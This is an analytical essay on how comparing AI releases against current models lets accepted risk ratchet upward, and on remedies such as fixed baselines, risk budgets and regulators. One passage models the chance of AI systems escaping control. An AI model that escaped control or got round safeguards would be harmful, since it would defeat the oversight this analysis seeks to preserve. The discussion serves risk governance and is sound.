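| 9 | 1.09 times | 1% | 9.4% | Pass |
| 10 | 1.10 times | 1% | 10.5% | Fail |
| 70 | 2.0 times | 1% | 101% | Fail |
| 120 | 3.3 times | 1% | 230% | Fail |

With a moving baseline and a 1% limit, all 120 releases pass. With a fixed baseline and a 10% limit, the tenth release fails, at the end of the first month. Its developer could fairly complain that it had added no more risk than each of the other nine. Under a fixed limit, developers share one allowed increase in risk, and they would still have to agree on how to divide it.

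A developer can also get a large increase in risk past a moving baseline by spreading it over several releases. A model that raised the risk by 5% would fail a test that allows 1%, but five successive versions could each add 1%, pass the test, and together reach the same level. This can happen without any intent to evade the rule, because companies have ordinary commercial reasons to release often. Anthropic, for example, released Opus 5.5 in September, a few weeks after Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*).

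Measurement errors make the risk rise faster. If each model added 2% when its developer had measured 1%, the risk after 120 releases would be almost 11 times its starting level. Random errors wouldn't cancel out, because developers release the models whose risk they have underestimated and hold back some whose risk they have overestimated.

### When the increases add up

The formula gives the maximum risk the rule allows, not a forecast. Developers may add less risk than they are allowed, and a release can lower the risk if it helps defenders more than attackers or draws users away from a less safe product. Whether the increases add up also depends on the kind of danger.

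The risk of misuse may depend mainly on the most capable model without working safeguards. If so, ten equally capable unprotected models are hardly worse than one, and a release matters only if it is more capable than every earlier unprotected model. If one release in ten set such a record, there would be 12 steps in the year instead of 120, and the risk would rise by about 13% instead of 230%. Extra developers would no longer multiply the risk, but the most capable unprotected model would still improve by a permitted step each time somebody set a record.

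The openly available baseline can rise a long way in general ability while barely rising in a particular dangerous capability. O'Brien (July 2026) reported in *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 appeared to be catching up with the best versions of Claude and ChatGPT, and had topped one coding ranking. But K3 was much further behind at creating the most severe kind of software exploit.

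Loss of control is closer to the original arithmetic, since each system adds its own chance of disaster. If 120 systems each had an independent 1% chance a year of escaping control, the chance of at least one escaping that year would be about 70%. If every developer shut down its old model when it released a new one, only ten would be running at any time, and the yearly chance would be just under 10%. Only open-weight releases are irreversible, because companies can withdraw closed models.

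Comparing a new system with the existing one is much safer when the new one replaces it and has to be at least as good. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) considers AI systems that take over an existing process, where the comparison is meant to ensure improvement without added risk. Similarly, a European transport principle requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Both use a moving baseline, but with d set to zero. Each improvement then becomes the minimum for the next system, so the risk can only stay level or fall.

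Accepted risk can still rise when each new system replaces an old one, if the rule allows the new system to be even slightly worse. Suppose a government lets an AI system score bids for contracts if it is at most 2 percentage points less accurate than whatever it replaces. The first system might be 2 points less accurate than the human scorers, which could be reasonable given the time saved. The fifth could be 10 points less accurate than the humans, without anyone having decided that a 10-point loss was acceptable.

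Fixed limits in other industries don't necessarily cap total risk either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites US aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. If airlines flew twice as many hours at that rate, they should expect twice as many such failures. But each new aircraft has to meet the same limit, so its designers can't use an earlier aircraft's poor record to justify a slightly worse record for theirs.

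### Small steps, reckless rivals and mutual citation

Critics of moving baselines have mostly worried that small increases in risk will add up, as in Alaga and Chen's warning about cumulative risk. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members use marginal assessments, describes the problem in nearly the same terms, calling it "risk creep."

Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly getting hotter. They stress that it could happen even if companies assessed marginal risk perfectly, so better tests would not be enough to prevent it. They also expect a gradual rise in risk to provoke less immediate public opposition than a sudden one, though researchers or journalists might notice the trend, especially after a visible accident.

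Accepted risk can also jump in one step that no careful developer approved. Suppose the yearly risk is 1.0% and a reckless company raises it to 2.0% by publishing an unprotected model. Nine other companies then decide that their safeguards no longer achieve much and remove them, each adding 0.1 percentage points, which brings the total to 2.9%. The nine have caused almost half of the increase, although each stayed well within a limit of 0.2 points.

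Williams and colleagues call this a "race to the bottom", because comparing models with competitors' "enables the least responsible actor to set the industry baseline". They think the other companies could quickly relax their safeguards to avoid a competitive disadvantage, unless a government or regulator can intervene. A regulator could prevent this kind of jump by stopping a single release, but to prevent the boiling-frog dynamic it would have to track the total increase in risk across releases.

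Two developers can also use each other as an excuse. Suppose the risk is 1.0% if neither company A nor company B offers an unprotected model, 2.0% if one of them does, and 2.05% if both do. Once both models are available, each company can correctly say that withdrawing its own would reduce the risk by only 0.05 percentage points. But if both withdrew, the risk would fall by 1.05 points, so neither company's statement shows that the two models together are harmless.

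The first of the two releases should have failed the test, since it added a full percentage point. But it could have passed if the company could count a release that hadn't happened yet. Anthropic's 2024 clause, for example, let Anthropic act on a forecast about a competitor. If A and B both had such a clause, each could predict that the other was about to release an unprotected model and lower its own safeguards in response. Both predictions would then come true, even if neither company would have acted without the other.

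OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's would prevent the most direct version of this rise in accepted risk. If both companies made the same promise, they couldn't both keep it while citing each other, because two companies can't each have stronger safeguards than the other. They could still both cite a third company with very weak safeguards, and each lower its own to just above that company's level.

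### Three replies

Developers can reply that the world's baseline will rise whatever any one company does. This is largely true in the example with ten developers. If one of them had released nothing all year, the risk would have reached 2.9 times its starting level instead of 3.3.

That difference is bigger than the developer's own assessments would suggest. The developer assessed each of its twelve releases as raising the risk by 1%, but together they left the yearly risk higher by 37% of the starting level. This is because every later release by a competitor also raises the risk the developer has already added. The true effect could be smaller if competitors sped up to take the developer's customers in its absence, or larger if they had been learning from its models.

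All ten developers can give this reply, and together they are responsible for the entire rise, so it isn't a reason for them to reject an agreement.

Another reply, which the Frontier Model Forum and Anthropic have both made in some form, is that a fixed standard would bind only careful developers. The effect of such a partial standard depends on how the risks combine. If five of the ten developers stopped and the others released at the same pace as before, the risk after a year would be 1.8 times its starting level, compared with the original 3.3 times. But if the risk depends only on the most capable unprotected model, and a careless developer always has that model, the others' restraint would make no difference. The reply is therefore strongest for misuse of open-weight models, and much weaker for accidents and loss of control.

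Defences also improve. The ten developers' releases raise the risk by about 10.5% a month, so defences would have to cut it by about 9.5% a month to keep it level. If they cut it by 5% a month, the risk would still reach almost 1.8 times its starting level in a year. If they cut it by 15% a month, it would fall to less than half its starting level, even though each of the year's 120 releases increased it.

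Defences might improve fast enough to offset the risk added by each release, but developers can't establish this by testing their models one at a time. They would also need to measure how fast the defences improve. Even if the total risk stayed level, people would depend more and more on those defences. If attackers found a way around all of the year's improvements, the risk would jump to 3.3 times its starting level.

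### Whether it has happened

Developers have judged new models against earlier ones, but that is only one part of a ratchet. The clearest evidence of a ratchet would be a series of release decisions about the same danger, each accepting a little more risk because of the previous release, along with some measurement of the total increase, and the available evidence is much weaker than that.

OpenAI published gpt-oss even though it might marginally increase what open models could do in biology. This looks like a single case of accepting added risk. For accepted risk to rise with each release, a later developer would have to cite gpt-oss to justify a slightly more dangerous model, and another developer would have to cite that model in turn.

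Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better example, because it passed its developer's comparison with an open rival but still raised the baseline in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. The next open developer can now count Kimi K3.1 Pro among the models already available. This case involves cyberattacks, while gpt-oss was mainly compared on biology, so neither comparison builds on the other.

Comparisons with a developer's own earlier models can also show improvement. According to Franzen, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure in an automated behavioural audit covering about 2,000 scenarios. If each new model behaves better than the last, this part of the baseline is getting stricter. But the total risk may not be falling, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rarer occasions when it behaves badly.

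Anthropic also openly accepted more risk when it released new models in September, after raising several of its risk ratings in August. But it doesn't seem to have used competitors' models to justify this, so the higher ratings aren't evidence that a moving baseline caused the increase.

Some recent proposals would build a moving baseline into the rules. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) recommends the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open models that exceed the best closed ones. Open models at the same level would get standardised tests, and those well below it would need only simplified evaluation and self-governance. As closed models improve, an open model could therefore move from the strictest tier to the least strict within a year or two, without becoming any less useful to an attacker.

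The proposal recognises that a comparison at release can't show how much harm a model will eventually cause. It gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. Stronger reasoning made misuse of the model more practical if users could get around its safeguards, and further training could weaken those safeguards. But the proposal's three levels of scrutiny depend on how capable the model is compared with closed models, whose developers can still monitor their users. An open model could add much more risk than a closed model with the same capability.

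### Changes to the safety policies

The most systematic evidence is about what companies promise, which can weaken even if no one has measured a change in risk. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracked individual commitments through twelve revisions of seven developers' safety policies. It counted a change as material if it altered, for example, the commitment's scope, its threshold or how strongly it bound the company.

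Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. These made up the majority of changes in nine of the twelve revisions. The share stays between 67% and 78% when any single developer is left out, so the result doesn't depend on one company.

However, the 75% leaves out 173 new commitments. Weakened, removed and moved commitments make up just under half of all the changes if every new one counts as an improvement. Some new commitments may be worth more than the old ones, and others much less, so a count can't show whether a policy as a whole became weaker. Zhu also used AI models to classify the changes and resolved the disputed cases without a second human coder.

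One of the changes replaced a fixed baseline with a less definite one. Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research had referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The revised version drops the dates and the example of a doubling and refers only to "historical rates", although the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

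If the pace of AI progress rose by 80% every two years, after four years it would be 3.2 times the original pace, well past a doubling. But if "historical" meant the previous two years, the pace would never exceed 1.8 times the baseline, however long the acceleration continued. Google DeepMind may mean a longer period, but readers can no longer tell from the threshold.

Developers have also tightened parts of their policies. Google DeepMind's next revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened. Anthropic's version 3 dropped the clause that let the company lower its safeguards in response to a rival, though Zhu found that the same revision weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments and strengthened only four.

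Zhu's study shows that written standards often loosen, but it doesn't establish that rivals' releases are the cause. A company may weaken a promise because a competitor never made it, or because its own staff have found the promise unworkable.

People outside the companies can still lose track of commitments that have been loosened. Zhu found that developers' own accounts of their revisions didn't clearly identify 70% of the changes that loosened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. An auditor who reads only the latest policy will check the company against the weaker commitment without knowing that it replaced a stronger one.

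## Ways to stop the baseline from rising

The simplest way to stop a baseline from rising is to fix it at a particular date. If developers compare every model with a world that has only the AI of 2023, no release can make the next one look safer. In principle, this blocks every route by which accepted risk rises. Small increases all count towards the same total, a reckless rival's model stays out of the comparison, and two companies can't raise the baseline by citing each other's models.

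*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar argument. It accepts that comparing a new language model with others can help assess a single release, but warns that using existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk". It is strictest about open weights, because nobody can withdraw them. A developer should not justify one open release by showing how little it adds to the last one.

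A fixed baseline puts developers who release late at a disadvantage. Once earlier models have used up the permitted increase, every later model fails, even one that adds almost no risk. Developers will then press for a later baseline date, and the baseline can start rising again through these updates. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly risk was 0.3% in 2023 and that developers may add 0.5 percentage points. If the risk reaches 0.8% in 2026 and the baseline is moved to that year, the limit becomes 1.3%. If the risk reaches that limit by 2029 and the baseline is moved again, the limit becomes 1.8%, six times the original risk. But each update at least requires a decision that people can see and argue about.

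A threshold can also be defined by a task instead of a year, so that nobody has to work out what AI could do in 2023. Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards for any model that can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No model released before 2026 had done this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six. The test doesn't become easier or harder for the next model when a rival passes it.

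Evaluators have to fix the computing budget because scores depend on it. Anterola and colleagues wanted to prevent one lucky run from deciding the matter, so they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the kind of interval they chose, a single success always meets this requirement. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a number.

### Publishing the total next to the increase

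Developers could instead keep comparing their models with current ones but also publish the total risk. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) want future standards to require developers to at least say which baseline they use, as Alaga and Chen recommend, and how they define marginal risk.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates a baseline for every part of an attack scenario without language models, using historical rates, case studies and expert opinion. It then estimates how much risk the models add. Loss of control has no such baseline, because without the AI there would be nothing to lose control of.

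The developer should give the increase in absolute terms. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

If ten releases in a row each add 0.1 percentage points to a yearly risk that starts at 1.0%, all ten marginal reports will show the same reassuring 0.1-point increase. If the reports also include the total, readers can see it rise from 1.1% after the first release to 2.0% after the tenth, which is double the original risk.

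Nobody can estimate the total that precisely. If an honest estimate is "between 0.3% and 5%", all ten increases fit inside the range, and the tenth report may look just like the first. Developers should therefore also publish the sum of the increases since a stated date, which is one percentage point here. They can calculate this without knowing the starting level, but errors in the individual estimates also add up. If each release really added 0.2 points instead of 0.1, the published sum would be a full point too low.

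Reporting takes little effort and makes small steps visible, but it doesn't block anything by itself. A developer can publish a higher risk rating and release the next model anyway, as Anthropic did in September 2026.

### A budget for added risk

A cumulative budget limits that running sum. Each release uses up some of the permitted increase, and when none is left, developers must stop releasing models or reduce the risk elsewhere.

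*CENTRY* (2026) describes a budget of this kind within a single AI system. The system's data, hardware and models each have a maximum risk, and together they must not exceed a total. The system can stay within the total even if one part exceeds its maximum, because another part may be below its own. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which risk managers in other fields sometimes deliberately accept such trades. For AI, it would be safer to keep a separate budget for each danger. Otherwise, a developer could use better protection against cyberattacks to justify a model that helps people build biological weapons.

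*marginal risk is bs* mentions a looser alternative, a limit on how fast a developer may add risk, but reports no known proposals for one. It would stop a developer from getting a large increase approved in small pieces, since only the sum over the year would count. But ten developers allowed 0.1 points a year each could still add a full point every year, so the baseline would keep rising, though more slowly, unless there were a limit on the total.

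Somebody then has to divide the budget among the developers. If it is first come, first served, they will rush to claim it. Equal shares would reward a company that split itself in two, and shares based on past releases would favour whoever has already added the most risk. The government could auction the shares, which would at least make developers pay, but the government would be selling permission to endanger people who have not agreed to the risk.

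The account is hard to keep accurate when risks overlap. Suppose model A or model B alone would add 0.5 percentage points, but both together would add only 0.55. If A comes out first, the account keeper charges A's developer 0.5 points and B's developer 0.05. A's developer later withdraws its model and gets its 0.5 points back. The account now shows 0.05 points in use, although B alone is adding 0.5.

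The keeper therefore has to recalculate the total whenever a model is released or withdrawn. The charge to B's developer will rise tenfold because of something a rival did. If A had open weights, its developer could never get the 0.5 points back, because withdrawing the model from sale wouldn't remove the copies people already had.

A developer can't be trusted to keep this account, because it lacks its rivals' data and would benefit from a low figure. An industry body could collect the data, but its members would be setting their own allowances. A public body that can demand evidence is the best candidate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues in which 51% to 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk.

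At present, even a public body could keep only a rough account. Anterola and colleagues used illustrative figures to calculate how far a developer would have to restrict a model capable of whole cyberattacks to keep the added damage below $1 billion a year. They found that the model's exposure to attackers would have to fall to about 1.5% of what it would be if anyone could use it. The calculation uses an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the low end of that range, the 1.5% becomes 7.5%, and at the high end it becomes 0.75%. Uncertainty about the baseline alone therefore changes the answer tenfold.

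### Staying safer than the rival

OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards more protective than those of the rival it cites does little good if that rival's safeguards keep getting worse. In this hypothetical sequence, the share of dangerous requests that a developer stops is always at least five percentage points higher than its rival's.

| Stage | Dangerous requests the rival stops | Dangerous requests the developer stops | Dangerous requests the developer answers |
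|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 95% | 5% |
| After the rival's first cut | 60% | 65% | 35% |
| After its second cut | 40% | 45% | 55% |
| After its third cut | 20% | 25% | 75% |

The developer keeps its promise throughout, but ends up answering 15 times as large a share of dangerous requests as it did at the start. The promise to stay ahead of the rival prevents none of these cuts, though OpenAI's separate condition about overall risk might prevent some.

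The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers at least match the industry's current baseline. The effect of this depends on how they calculate the baseline. Suppose five companies stop 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 50% of dangerous requests. The average is 80%. If every company above the average drops to it, the new average is 74%. If they do this again, the average falls to 69%. If they continue, the four better companies end up close to 50%, even though the worst company never changes.

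If the baseline is the median company, the two best companies drop from 95% and 90% to 85% and stop there, because the median hasn't moved. The Forum's suggestion would therefore be much safer with the median than with the average, although the median can still fall if enough companies weaken their safeguards for other reasons.

A developer could also promise always to stop at least, say, 90% of dangerous requests, whatever its rivals do. That would solve the problem, but the safety argument would then depend almost entirely on the fixed minimum. To check either kind of promise, outsiders need information about safeguards, and attackers could use some of it too. For that reason, the Forum suggests that developers could share the information privately.

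### How railways, aircraft and nuclear plants do it

European rail regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, but it requires the new ones to be no more dangerous. Williams and colleagues call this principle GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". "Globally" means that an operator may accept more danger in one part of the system if it compensates by reducing danger in another.

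Suppose three railways have 1, 2 and 5 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres. If the safest one replaces its signalling, GAMAB requires it to keep its rate at or below 1. Under a competitor clause, it could let its rate rise to almost 5 by comparing itself with the most dangerous railway.

GAMAB would have to be adapted for AI. It assumes that the new system replaces the old one, but a new model usually joins the models already in use. It also accepts however much risk the old system had. A version for AI would have to let a developer release a model only if the total risk was no higher afterwards. If the model added 0.1 percentage points of risk, the developer would first have to remove the same amount by withdrawing an older model or paying for a defence.

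Aviation and nuclear regulators also use absolute limits. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts the American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one plane.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the usual rule in safety regulation is ALARP, which requires operators to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

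ALARP allows some marginal reasoning. An operator can refuse a safety measure that costs a lot and achieves very little, and an AI developer could make the same argument against a filter that attackers easily avoid. But neither can use this argument to exceed the upper limit on risk, however dangerous a competitor is.

The US nuclear regulator's benchmark is less than one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years. The forum post *quantitative ai risk assessment* argues that imperfect numerical estimates made such limits possible. Critics disputed the probabilities in an early study, WASH-1400, but the study found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the danger than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on. The accident at Three Mile Island followed that pattern four years later. Estimates of AI risk could also be useful before they are precise. They will probably be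 harder to make, because reactors don't gain new abilities every few months and few people are trying to make them fail.

### A regulator for the total

Campos and colleagues describe how a regulator could turn a limit on total risk into requirements for individual developers. The regulator would first state how much risk society accepts from AI as a whole, for example no more than a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Researchers would then work out which test scores signal danger and how much protection a model with those scores needs. Any two of the accepted risk, the test score and the protection determine the third.

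This has the opposite effect to a competitor clause. If a reckless company's release uses up part of the accepted risk, less remains for everyone else, and a model with the same test score needs stronger protection than before. Careful developers would understandably find this unfair. A regulator could reduce the unfairness by acting against the reckless company first, if it has authority over that company.

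In principle, such a regulator could stop the baseline from rising through small steps, a reckless rival, or developers citing one another. Williams and colleagues thought a gradual rise in risk was especially plausible if no body monitored total risk, but they left remedies to later briefs. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would be subject to the limit, also accepts that developers can't decide on their own how much risk is acceptable.

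However, a regulator can't track the total risk by counting catastrophes. If the yearly risk is 1%, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe is about 90%. If the yearly risk doubles to 2%, that chance is still about 82%. The regulator would have to follow warning signs, such as failed attacks, smaller incidents and the capabilities of new models. It would also need a margin for error. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* includes an option that, like an equivalence test, requires the upper end of the confidence interval to be below the limit.

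Outsiders can already check some common thresholds, but Anterola and colleagues point out that no institution can enforce them across companies. California's SB 53, for example, penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for missing a shared standard. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, almost 97% of experts thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment when a model crosses a threshold. Getting governments to agree on the threshold is likely to be harder, and a national regulator has little power over a model that a foreign company puts online.

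It is also unclear how to judge a total made up of very different harms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists this as unsolved, along with how to measure risk so that a build-up across the whole industry is noticeable. The paper deliberately proposes no solutions, and assigns the measurement problem to developers, researchers, outside evaluators, standards bodies and intergovernmental organisations. With so many groups responsible, there is an obvious danger that none of them will work on it.

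### When nobody can recall the model

All these remedies work best before a dangerous open-weight model comes out. Suppose the limit on yearly risk is 1.5% and one such model has already raised the total to 2%. A regulator could keep the total from rising further by refusing every later release, but couldn't bring it back down. The regulator might be tempted to raise the limit to 2%, but that would repeat the ratchet with official approval.

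Developers can still delay the next model. Özcan and colleagues recommend releasing models in tiers, with wider access only after the developer has shown that it is safe. Suppose that an open model would add 1 percentage point of risk a year if released today, but only 0.2 points once software companies had spent six months fixing the flaws it can exploit. Waiting those six months would avoid about half a percentage point of risk, but it would also delay the model's benefits.

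Detection has to rely less on monitoring the model. Investigators can still look for suspicious purchases, network intrusions and unusual disease outbreaks. Companies that run open models for customers can also watch for misuse by less careful attackers.

Societal defences work whichever model an attacker used. If better defences halve both the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm it does, they cut the expected harm to a quarter. But some defences take much longer to build than others. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* notes that physical defences against biological and similar attacks are often slower and more expensive than software patches, and suggests that it may be right to set the threshold earlier for those dangers.

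That is also a reason to take seriously Alaga and Chen's advice that developers should prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. If the yearly risk is rising by 0.1 percentage points a month, the limit is 2%, and a new defence takes a year to build, work on it has to begin by the time the risk reaches 0.8%.
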